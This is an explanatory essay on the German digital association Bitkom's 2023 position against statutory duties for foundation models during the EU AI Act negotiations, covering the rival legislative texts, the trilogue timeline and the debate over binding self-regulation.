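# Bitkom's 2023 position on foundation models in the EU AI Act

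## Bitkom and the 2023 dispute over regulating AI models

Bitkom is the main association of Germany's digital industry. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Bitkom opposed statutory duties aimed at AI models and asked lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI instead. It accepted that companies supplying general-purpose AI should give their customers the information they need to comply with the law. From November it also supported binding self-regulation, in which model developers would help write codes that they would then have to follow.

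The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Central to the Act is a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices outright, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and require little of most other software. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and places it on the market) would have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, would have fewer duties.

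All of this assumes that somebody knows what the system is for. A company that sells software for screening loan applications does, but a company that sells a language model can't list everything its customers will do with it, because the same model can draft a letter, translate a contract or screen a loan application. In 2023 the EU had to decide what obligations to place on companies that sell such models.

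### Whom Bitkom represented, and who spoke for it

In an October position paper, Bitkom (2023) reported having more than 2,200 member companies, with a combined annual turnover of 200 billion euros in Germany and more than 2 million employees. The members included 1,000 small or medium-sized companies, more than 500 start-ups and, according to Bitkom, "almost all global players". Of the members, 82 percent had their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU, 7 percent in the United States and 3 percent in other countries. These percentages are a poor guide to influence because they count a ten-person software house the same as Microsoft.

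Three people spoke for Bitkom: its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, and two successive presidents, Achim Berg and Ralf Wintergerst. Berg had served three terms, the most the statutes allow, when the members unanimously elected Wintergerst to succeed him on 20 June 2023. Wintergerst was group chief executive of Giesecke+Devrient, a security technology company (Bitkom, 2023). The election came six days after the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, so Berg led the association during the spring debate and Wintergerst during the negotiations that followed.

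The members elected a whole board that day, and those elected did not obviously share the same interests. Jonas Andrulis, founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, was a new member. Marianne Janik, who headed Microsoft's German subsidiary, also had a seat, and Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Six of the sixteen members came from the German arms of foreign groups: Accenture, Microsoft, Nokia, Samsung, Telefónica and Vodafone. The board's makeup does not show who drafted Bitkom's papers. But although Aleph Alpha competed with OpenAI, both it and Microsoft had reason to dislike legal duties on models, which may be part of why such a broad association could hold one position.

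### Models and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, computed from training data, that turns an input into an output. A system is something people can use, and it usually contains other software besides the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI has put models such as GPT-4 behind a chat window and added user accounts, filters and other ordinary software. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, write that the general-purpose system is "downstream" of the model and can be an implementation of it, but is not the same thing.

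The negotiators' terms roughly followed this distinction. The Parliament wrote of foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote of general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems, which the provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. The final Act uses a third term, GPAI model, for roughly what the Parliament had called a foundation model.

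Other companies can also build on GPT-4. Suppose one buys access and makes a program that grades school exams. That is a high-risk use, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system and has all the duties of Articles 8 to 15, even though it did not train the model and can't look inside it. OpenAI's duties in this case would have depended on which of three texts applied.

### Three starting texts

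The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not explicitly mention GPAI. It came closest in recital 60, part of the explanatory preamble, where the Commission called on suppliers of pre-trained models and other components to cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. OpenAI would have been expected to give the exam-grading company some unspecified help, but the company would have had the legal obligations.

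The Council took about a year and a half to settle its position on general-purpose AI, and changed direction during that time. As Kohn and van Neerven recount, the Slovenian presidency first added an article under which the Act would cover general-purpose AI only when it was sold or used for a specific application within the Act's scope. In 2022, the French and then the Czech presidency instead proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk use.

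In the version that the governments finally agreed on, certain high-risk requirements would apply to such GPAI systems only through an implementing act, a follow-up rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. The Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment, and the act would then specify how the requirements should apply. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) states that the reason for this route was to leave the governments the final say. Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid these obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions for use.

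In the exam-grading case, OpenAI would therefore have had to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that nobody had yet written, unless it had ruled out all high-risk uses. If it had, the company grading exams would have been using the model against OpenAI's instructions.

Bitkom's papers date the Council's position to November 2022 in one place and December in another. Both dates have a basis, since the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 18 November and ministers adopted it on 6 December (Council of the EU, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The governments had therefore agreed on their wording before the public had access to ChatGPT, which dominated the later debate, while the Parliament had half a year to react to it.

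The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and put the duties on the model itself. Under the new Article 28b in the European Parliament's text, the provider of a foundation model would have had to do the following:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
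- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which includes examining the sources and looking for bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them extensively;
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, and make the model's consumption measurable;
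- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data.

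Article 28b had no threshold of size or capability. It covered every foundation model, whether the provider sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. OpenAI would have had to meet all of these obligations for GPT-4 even if no company used it for a high-risk purpose such as grading exams.

The Parliament softened the article in several places. The word "appropriate" qualified many of its requirements, providers could take the state of the art into account, and the energy-saving duty would not have applied until the relevant standards existed. In an accompanying recital, the Parliament explained that the duties did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk. In another, it conceded that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It had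 thus acknowledged at least some of the difficulty behind Bitkom's complaint that parts of Article 28b were unworkable.

It went ahead anyway because the downstream company has no control over how the developer builds the model, and usually has little bargaining power to demand changes. Bitkom stressed that the developer does not know how the model will eventually be used. Both points apply to the exam-grading case, where OpenAI doesn't know about the exams and the downstream company can't retrain GPT-4. The disagreement was about whether the law should first address the downstream company's lack of control or the developer's lack of knowledge, and how far sharing information between the companies could make up for the other. The Spanish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, compared the two amended texts in the Council of the European Union's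 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It judged that they dealt with different parts of the supply chain but came from the same concerns.

### From the Parliament's vote to the December agreement

With both positions adopted, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission could begin the trilogues, the negotiations in which they settle the text of an EU law. The main dates in 2023 were these:

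- 14 June: the Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The trilogues start the same month.
- 13 July: Bitkom publishes its paper for the negotiations, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). A shorter one, on GPAI and foundation models alone, follows in October.
- 24 October: negotiators appear close to a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most capable models only.
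- 5 November: the Spanish presidency presents a draft on those lines.
- 9 and 10 November: France and Germany, with Italy's support, reject the plan, and talks on foundation models break down.
- 19 November: the Commission offers a compromise that drops the term "foundation model". By the next day the Spanish presidency is also responding to a joint non-paper (an informal position document) in which France, Germany and Italy propose mandatory self-regulation.
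- 28 November: the presidency asks the member states how far they can accept a revised text.
- 6 December: the fifth trilogue opens. By early the next morning the negotiators have provisional terms for general-purpose AI, as reported in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, and law enforcement becomes the main obstacle.
- 8 December: late at night, they reach political agreement on the whole Act.

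Accounts of the November breakdown differ by a day. Kohn and van Neerven place it on 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party that they say the Parliament's representatives ended early. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) gives 10 November. Members of the Parliament do not normally take part in the Council's working parties, so most likely there were two meetings, one on Thursday the 9th, where governments objected to the Spanish draft, and one on Friday the 10th, where the Parliament's side learned of the objections. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) supports this, reporting that the Parliament's representatives left Friday's technical trilogue together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out, and he also gives Friday as the date in IAPP's *After unexpected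 roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. At that moment he would have put the chance of success at 10 percent at most.

Kohn and van Neerven call the three governments' move a sudden U-turn, made under pressure from national AI companies, and name Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral. "Sudden" is probably too strong, because Bitkom's October paper had already welcomed a statement by the German government and a separate non-paper from France and four smaller member states, both of which aimed to take foundation models out of the Act. In November, large states began to press the point against a nearly finished compromise. Their argument was also close to Bitkom's. Mangin reports in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that France and Germany argued the law should address the risk of AI systems and not the models.

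France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government on their side to block the law, because together they hold nearly half of the EU's population and a qualified majority in the Council requires states representing at least 65 percent of it. On 21 November Table.Media reported that statutory rules for foundation models were not expected to win a majority in the Council, and that the three countries' alternative had met with rejection in the Parliament. Both sides had little time to reach a deal, because Spain's presidency ended with the year and European elections were due in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven thought a deal after about February would come too late for the outgoing Parliament to pass the Act.

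## Why Bitkom wanted rules for uses and not for models

Bitkom's case against Article 28b rested on a claim about knowledge. A company that trains a foundation model doesn't know what its customers will do with it, and Bitkom held that nobody can judge a risk without knowing that. In its October paper, Bitkom argued roughly as follows:

1. The risks of AI arise in concrete applications.
2. The provider of a foundation model doesn't know which applications other companies will build on it.
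3. The provider therefore can't properly assess or reduce the risks.
4. The duties should therefore fall on the companies that know the application, and the provider should give them the information they need to comply.

Bitkom added that a developer's assessment would be "significantly worse" than one by a company that knew the model's purpose. The Parliament's text would have required the developer's assessment in addition to the downstream company's, because the provider of a high-risk system kept all its own duties. Bitkom's objection would be serious if the developer's assessment had replaced the downstream company's.

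Bitkom gave the example of one foundation model used in two products, a skin cancer detector and a system for screening job applicants. Skin colour strongly affects the risk of skin cancer, so the detector has to take it into account, but the hiring system must never do so. Training the model to disregard skin colour would make the hiring system fairer but the detector more dangerous. Bitkom concluded that the same model called for "two diametrically opposed risk assessments".

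The argument suited the kind of law the Commission had proposed. In a Bitkom statement on 14 June, the day of the Parliament's vote, Achim Berg asked the EU to keep to the New Legislative Framework, the product rules behind the CE mark (Bitkom, 2023). Under those rules, a manufacturer checks a product against its intended purpose, but a foundation model has no single purpose. Some of this reasoning survives in the final Act. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers still have to assess the concrete risk of their systems themselves, and the requirements for high-risk systems vary with the intended purpose.

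### How the demands changed

From May to October, Bitkom kept to the principle that rules should apply to uses, but it changed what it asked lawmakers to do about models. In a short statement on 11 May, when the Parliament's committees voted on their draft, Berg called for rules on applications that might carry a high risk, for instance in health care or transport (Bitkom, 2023). He said blanket rules for a technology would stifle research and new business models. By 14 June his main complaint was the size of the high-risk category, which he feared could include almost half of all AI applications. On generative AI he asked for clarity and for rules that work in practice.

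In its paper of 13 July, Bitkom preferred a law that did not mention foundation models, since in its view recital 60 and the high-risk rules already dealt with them. If lawmakers kept Article 28b, Bitkom wanted them to delete the duties to monitor risks, mitigate bias, evaluate the model, save energy and prevent illegal content. Developers would still have to supply technical documentation and instructions and run a quality management system, as long as their trade secrets were protected. Bitkom also asked for an exemption for models that a company uses only internally.

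Ralf Wintergerst took a harder line on 9 October, as Chancellor Olaf Scholz and President Emmanuel Macron began a two-day meeting. In a Bitkom statement, he warned that separate rules for foundation models, such as making their providers liable for other companies' applications, would put the development and use of these models in Europe seriously in doubt. He also said that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive the AI scene out of the EU. But the Parliament had expressly declined to class foundation models as high-risk, and Article 28b did not make developers liable for what their customers built.

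According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, Scholz said after the meeting that the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe, and Macron warned against stifling innovation. Their wording was similar to Bitkom's, but both men had AI companies in their own countries to consider, so the similarity doesn't prove that Bitkom persuaded them.

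In its October paper, Bitkom rejected the Parliament's approach outright and welcomed the efforts of several governments to take foundation models out of the Act. It made five proposals for regulating GPAI instead:

- Lawmakers should define GPAI as "a directly usable AI application" that the provider intends for generally applicable functions.
- Providers and deployers of GPAI should have to share information, and each requirement should go to whoever can best control the risk. Providers would supply technical documentation and instructions for use.
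- Providers that release GPAI under open-source licences should face fewer requirements than commercial ones.
- Copyright, energy consumption and data protection should stay out of the GPAI rules.
- Providers should be able to avoid the high-risk obligations by excluding high-risk uses, as in the Council's Article 4c. A deployer should also be able to take over those obligations by contract, in which case the provider would have to hand over all the essential information.

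The first proposal's definition of GPAI covers directly usable applications, which include ChatGPT but not GPT-4 on its own. The duty to share information applied only to providers of GPAI, so on a plain reading of the October proposals, OpenAI would have owed the exam-grading company no documentation for GPT-4. In July, Bitkom had wanted developers of foundation models to supply that documentation. Another of the Parliament's amendments, which required component suppliers to help the makers of high-risk systems, might have closed the gap, but Bitkom didn't mention it in October. The EU's final definition, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, instead counts a model as general-purpose regardless of how the provider markets it.

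Bitkom also strengthened its factual claim. In July it had said that anticipating risks was "extremely costly and sometimes impossible" for developers. By October it considered meaningful regulation of models in advance "impossible". The only new support it gave was the skin colour example.

### What a developer can test in advance

Bitkom was right that no single rule about skin colour suits every use of a model. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about large language models. Researchers often measure fairness by comparing groups, for example by checking whether a model makes errors equally often for each. A model that passes on one population can fail on another, and the attributes it should ignore change with the task. A model may need to ignore gender in a lending decision but consider it in a medical one. Removing every attribute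 that might be sensitive in some use would leave the model with little useful information. The paper also notes that two models that each meet a fairness standard can fail it when combined, so certifying the foundation model would not show that the finished product is fair. The analysis is conceptual and not a mathematical proof, but it closely supports Bitkom's example.

A developer can still test whether its model tells such situations apart. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tests this with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions call for a distinction between groups. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. The other half call for equal treatment. The "difference awareness" score is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. The "contextual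 awareness" score is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of times the model drew a distinction when it should not have.

Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation then denied it.

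That last result supports Bitkom's position, because it suggests that a crude legal demand to remove bias could make a medical product worse. But Wang and colleagues found the problem by testing the models alone, outside any customer's product. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four of the question sets to ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna. They had each model decide whether the situation justified treating groups differently before answering. This method produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, which suggests that the models often had the ability but did not use it by default. A developer could act on that finding, though a deployer could also write the two-step instructions itself. Neither team tested a medical product, so the maker of a cancer detector would still have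 to test it on images of patients, as Bitkom's argument implies.

The code of practice under the final Act distinguishes between capabilities, propensities and affordances, which helps to sort these cases. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains capabilities as what a model can do, propensities as what it tends to do, and affordances as what its setting, including the interface and the users, makes possible. A developer can test capabilities and many propensities before it has any customers. Bitkom's argument is sound for affordances, but in October Bitkom applied it to all three.

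### Risks that come with the model

In April 2023, a group led by Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued for regulating models. Their paper, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Kak, Myers West and colleagues, 2023), had more than 50 signatories and pointed to risks that come from training data and design choices. Models had produced hate speech against minorities, and had memorised and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A model that has memorised somebody's medical record could reveal it in a poetry-writing app as well as in a hospital.

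The group claimed that only changes to the model could address such harms. This goes too far, since a deployer can, for example, filter phone numbers out of the answers. But then every deployer needs a filter for the same fault, and few can check the training data for what else the model may have memorised. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds that even a less advanced model can do serious harm if its effects spread widely through the companies that build on it.

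Other risks come from releasing a model at all. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns the danger that releasing a protein-generating model like ESM3 could make biological weapons easier to develop. A typical precaution is to restrict access, which is up to the developer. Bitkom wanted the duty to fall on whoever knows the use, but that can't work here because someone designing a weapon won't carry out a risk assessment.

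Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the best independent case for Bitkom's side in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that a phishing email looks like any other email. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. They made the same argument about pathogens, since most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions. However, they were writing mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to bias. They also allowed exceptions, including child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text.

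Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that ruling out either kind entirely is unhelpful. The evidence fits this view better than it fits Bitkom's October paper.

### Who can repair a model

Even when a risk depends on the use, the company that knows the use may be unable to do much about it. Bitkom recognised this, writing in July that downstream companies "need insights and control mechanisms" and that lawmakers must not shift the burden onto deployers who lack the data and know-how. Its October principle was that each requirement should go to whoever can best control the risk. If lawmakers applied this consistently, some duties would stay with the developer, because the exam-grading company cannot examine GPT-4's training data or retrain the model.

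Bitkom's best reply is that good information would be enough. Suppose the documentation for GPT-4 disclosed that it marks essays by non-native speakers too harshly. The exam-grading company could correct for that or buy a different model, and if enough customers did the same, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to fix the fault. Kak and colleagues supported this reply in part by conceding that no settled standard existed for evaluating such models, so rules could turn into box-ticking. But a developer can't document a fault it never looked for. In July Bitkom wanted to keep the duty to write documentation but delete the duties to evaluate the model and deal with bias, which would have produced much of the information the documentation needed.

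Kak and colleagues also opposed disclaimers like those in Article 4c, which they thought would leave all the responsibility with companies that lacked the resources and access to handle it. Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023) reports that two German business associations, the BVMW for small and mid-sized firms and the BVDW for the digital economy, similarly urged negotiators on 4 October not to push responsibility one-sidedly onto downstream companies.

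The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, took a middle position. The chambers' members range from kiosk owners to the largest listed companies, and presumably far more use AI models than develop them. In a paper of 15 November, DIHK (2023) agreed with Bitkom that much of Article 28b was unrealistic, and called it unreasonable to expect developers to foresee every risk in full. It also approved of Article 4c. But it wanted binding transparency rules for foundation models, so that smaller companies could rely on what developers told them, and it did not want the G7's voluntary code to replace these rules. This was close to what Bitkom had asked for in July.

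### The warning that developers would leave

Berg said in May that bans or excessively strict rules would push AI development out of Europe and that experts would take their knowledge elsewhere. Wintergerst gave a similar warning in October. Bitkom did not support either statement with a survey, a cost estimate or the name of a company that planned to leave. The nearest thing to evidence was an open letter, cited in a footnote in the July paper, from more than 150 "European users of AI" who opposed specific requirements for foundation models. TIME reported that the letter's organisers included Cédric O, a former French government minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, and a founding partner of one of Mistral's investors. The signatories may have been right, but they were giving an opinion, and some of the organisers had money at stake.

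The German Chambers of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) had asked companies for their views. Its *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (21 July 2023) reported that some firms considered parts of Article 28b unrealistic. The paper warned that small companies and start-ups might become unable to offer or develop foundation models in Germany, but it gave no figures either.

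A developer that moved abroad would still have been subject to Article 28b unless it also gave up its European customers, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A more plausible worry is that compliance costs are a heavier burden for a small company than for Microsoft or Google, so strict rules could have left Europe using American models and developing few of its own. Robert Habeck, the German economics minister, made roughly this argument in October, with Aleph Alpha as his example. On the same panel, Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder and by then a member of Bitkom's board, said that foundational technology needed no regulation. Habeck's argument supports lighter duties for small developers, but Bitkom's October proposals would have spared the largest ones too.

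### Keeping copyright out of the Act

The argument that developers can't know how their models will be used doesn't apply to copyright, because they copy works during training, before any customer uses the model. Bitkom instead objected that copyright had no place in a law about product safety. Berg had said this in June, and Bitkom published a separate paper on the subject in November.

Bitkom (2023) asked negotiators to delete the Parliament's proposed requirement that developers publish a summary of copyrighted training data. It argued that EU law already balanced the interests involved. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, which Bitkom took to include training AI models, unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form. A website can opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of the site web crawlers may visit. Bitkom also objected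 that developers can't establish the copyright status of every item in every country, that a summary might expose trade secrets, and that nobody had assessed the requirement's impact.

The argument about copyright status was a good one against the Parliament's wording, which would have made developers separate protected works from unprotected ones. It was much weaker against the Spanish presidency's October version, which called for a summary of the training content in general. Bitkom also rejected that approach and the presidency's plan for a standard template from a new AI Office.

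As a fallback, Bitkom drafted an amendment under which developers would publish a "clear and easily comprehensible report" on each foundation model's compliance with Article 4, without having to disclose trade secrets. Bitkom was therefore willing to accept a sufficiently narrow statutory duty on models. Rightholders would have had trouble checking such a report, because a film producer who has opted out can't tell from a developer's account of its own compliance whether the film was used for training anyway. SPIO, the German film industry's umbrella body, asked in its *Stellungnahme zu den KI Transparenzregelungen im AI Act* for rules that would make it possible to prove the use of protected works. A summary of the training content might not have proved the use of any one film, but it would have given the producer a starting point for investigating.

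## Binding self-regulation and the proposal of France, Germany and Italy

Bitkom's October proposals dealt with usable GPAI applications and gave the developer of a bare model almost no duties. The negotiators, by contrast, wanted a compromise between the Council's text and Article 28b, which had a long list of duties for developers of all foundation models. By late October they had nearly settled on a tiered approach.

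### Spain's tiered approach

The Spanish presidency circulated a plan for the trilogue of 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes its three tiers:

- Developers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, test it on benchmarks, and carry out internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff attack the model to find its weaknesses.
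- Developers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to admit outside red-teamers. The presidency meant to identify these models by the computing power used to train them.
- Extra rules would apply to GPAI systems in very wide use, which the presidency meant to identify by their number of registered business or private users.

Few companies would have reached the upper tier. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites an estimate of about ten, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The plan therefore spared most European developers the strictest duties, yet France and Germany opposed it. One reason, according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act*, was that the governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big ones. A company that hoped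 to catch up with OpenAI would also have reached the upper tier eventually.

In the draft of 5 November, the presidency asked developers of the most powerful models to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Kohn and van Neerven report that the Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. Two days later, the presidency proposed that the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties on foundation models and that it could demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

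Others in industry also disliked the tiers. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, comparing it to checking how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it. On 17 November Table.Media reported that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier scheme.

### What the three governments proposed

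France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The text, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The risks of AI lie in its application, so the Act should regulate GPAI systems and not the models underneath.
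2. For foundation models, the EU should avoid "un-tested norms" and rely for the time being on mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct.
3. There should not be two tiers of foundation models.
4. Developers must write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. This is the mandatory element. The card explains how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples of its contents include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.
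5. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and could check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to it, and it should make suspected violations public.
6. There would be no sanctions at first. If, after an observation period, developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches, a sanction system could follow, once somebody had analysed the failures and assessed the impact of penalties.

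At the last step, repeated breaches would only have raised the question of whether to create penalties, and the non-paper doesn't specify who would decide. It also mentions only breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer whose model card honestly described a serious bias would have complied even if it did nothing about the bias.

It's also unclear how mandatory the scheme was. The governments modelled it on the G7 code for AI developers and Article 69 of the draft Act, both voluntary. Reuters described the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that signed up. But the text itself requires a card for every foundation model and contains no opt-out for developers.

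### Bitkom's version

Ralf Wintergerst backed the proposal on 23 November. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), he called tiered regulation of foundation models an "Irrweg" (wrong track), arguing that it was based on model size, which did not measure the possible risks. He repeated Bitkom's arguments about unforeseeable uses and developers moving abroad. He also wanted thoroughness before speed, pointing to the legal uncertainties that remained five years after the EU's data protection regulation took effect.

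He made a fuller case on 5 December, the day before the final trilogue. He repeated the argument about unforeseeable uses and added that models were developing so fast that fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date. He said binding self-regulation did not mean an absence of rules, because companies, research institutions, developers, associations and civil society would work out standards together. These could be very specific and cover, for example, technical documentation, ethical principles or safety.

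The scheme Wintergerst described is more generous than the one he was endorsing. The three governments based the model cards on best practice among developers and gave civil society no part in writing them. They mentioned security but not ethical principles. They did describe a route to sanctions, though a long one, whereas neither of Wintergerst's statements mentions sanctions. Bitkom did not say whether "binding" meant a duty with a penalty attached or merely a promise that a company makes in public.

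The two language versions of the December statement also differ. In the German text, Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), the proposal would put "möglichst viele der Anforderungen" (as many of the requirements as possible) into self-regulation. The English version (Bitkom, 2023) has "the necessary requirements". The German wording allows some requirements to remain in the law, while the English could mean that the code would contain everything needed. This may just be a loose translation, but the dispute that week was over how much the law itself should require of developers.

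Bitkom had moved towards its critics in one respect by supporting the non-paper, which required a model card even for a bare model like GPT-4. Bitkom's October proposals had not included this requirement. The card might well have included the results of bias studies. But the scheme did not include the statutory duty to supply documentation that Bitkom had been prepared to accept in July. The exam-grading company would therefore have been entitled to more information, but would have had less recourse if OpenAI left something out.

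### How binding is a code without sanctions?

Three days after the non-paper appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, compared it with several other proposals. Its *Miles Apart* (2023) concludes that the non-paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models and GPAI systems, fell below even the recent American executive order, and proposed much less oversight and enforcement than the Spanish draft or the positions of the Parliament and the Council. The comparison with the Council's position is slightly unfair, because that position concerned GPAI systems, which the three governments still wanted the Act to regulate, although they proposed no specific duties for them.

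Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked how a rule could be mandatory without any means of enforcing it. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) dismissed the proposal as lofty ethical principles that nobody outside the company would check. This overstates the case, because a model card is a factual document and the non-paper provided for a body to receive complaints. But Bareis was right that the governments had not guaranteed an outside check, since that body "could" check the cards but was not required to. He also argued that the proposal would shift compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models.

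Others objected in the same fortnight. Bareis quotes a letter of 28 November in which AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would count as "a historic failure". On 30 November Table.Media reported that Germany's data protection authorities, which had experience of enforcing rules on technology companies, also opposed relying on self-regulation.

The best case for a trial period without penalties starts with the lack of settled methods for evaluating foundation models, which both sides admitted. Fining a developer for failing a test that experts can't agree on would be unfair. A few years of model cards could have shown regulators which requirements worked. Publicity also puts some pressure on developers, since a company that sells models to banks and hospitals doesn't want an authority to announce that its documentation is false.

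That case is strong for evaluations but weak for basic facts. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) estimated what each of a list of possible disclosures would cost a developer beyond its normal work. They put most at "minimal cost", including the computing power used, the model's capabilities and limits, and evaluation results. They expected "some cost" for describing the data sources, summarising the data, and reporting risks and how the developer had reduced them. The estimates were informal and left out lawyers' fees. Still, the list overlapped heavily with the governments' model card. If developers were going to publish this information anyway, a legal duty with a penalty for ignoring it would have cost the honest ones little more. The researchers asked companies that complained of the burden to name the items they found onerous,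 and Wintergerst names none in either of his statements.

### Do fixed rules become obsolete?

The AI Act's history supports Wintergerst's argument about the pace of development, because ChatGPT appeared only after the Commission and the member states had written their texts. Amending an EU regulation takes years, and a company may replace its model several times in that period.

But lawmakers can write a general duty into a statute and leave the details to something easier to change. The Parliament's flexible wording in Article 28b already did this in part. The Spanish draft left the definition of the most powerful models to the Commission, and Stanford CRFM wanted a new AI Office to set the threshold and change it quickly. The Commission's compromise of 19 November combined legal duties with codes of practice explaining how developers could meet them.

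In its paper on the tiered approach, Google (2023) accepted that the Act should state the objective of addressing new risks from foundation models. It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to determine which models were in scope and how developers should reduce the risks. This goes well beyond updating technical details, because the companies helping to write the codes could then influence whether the rules covered them. Wintergerst's argument is a reason to keep test methods and formats out of the Act, but not to leave out the duty to test or the penalty for not testing.

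### Model size as a measure of risk

Wintergerst's description of the tiers was not quite accurate. The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The Spanish plan relied on computing power for its second tier and on user numbers for its third. For language models, engineers estimate the computation like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

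A small model trained on many tokens (words or parts of words) can need as many computing operations as a larger model trained on fewer. But Wintergerst's main objection also applies to computing power, because neither it nor model size measures what people will do with the model.

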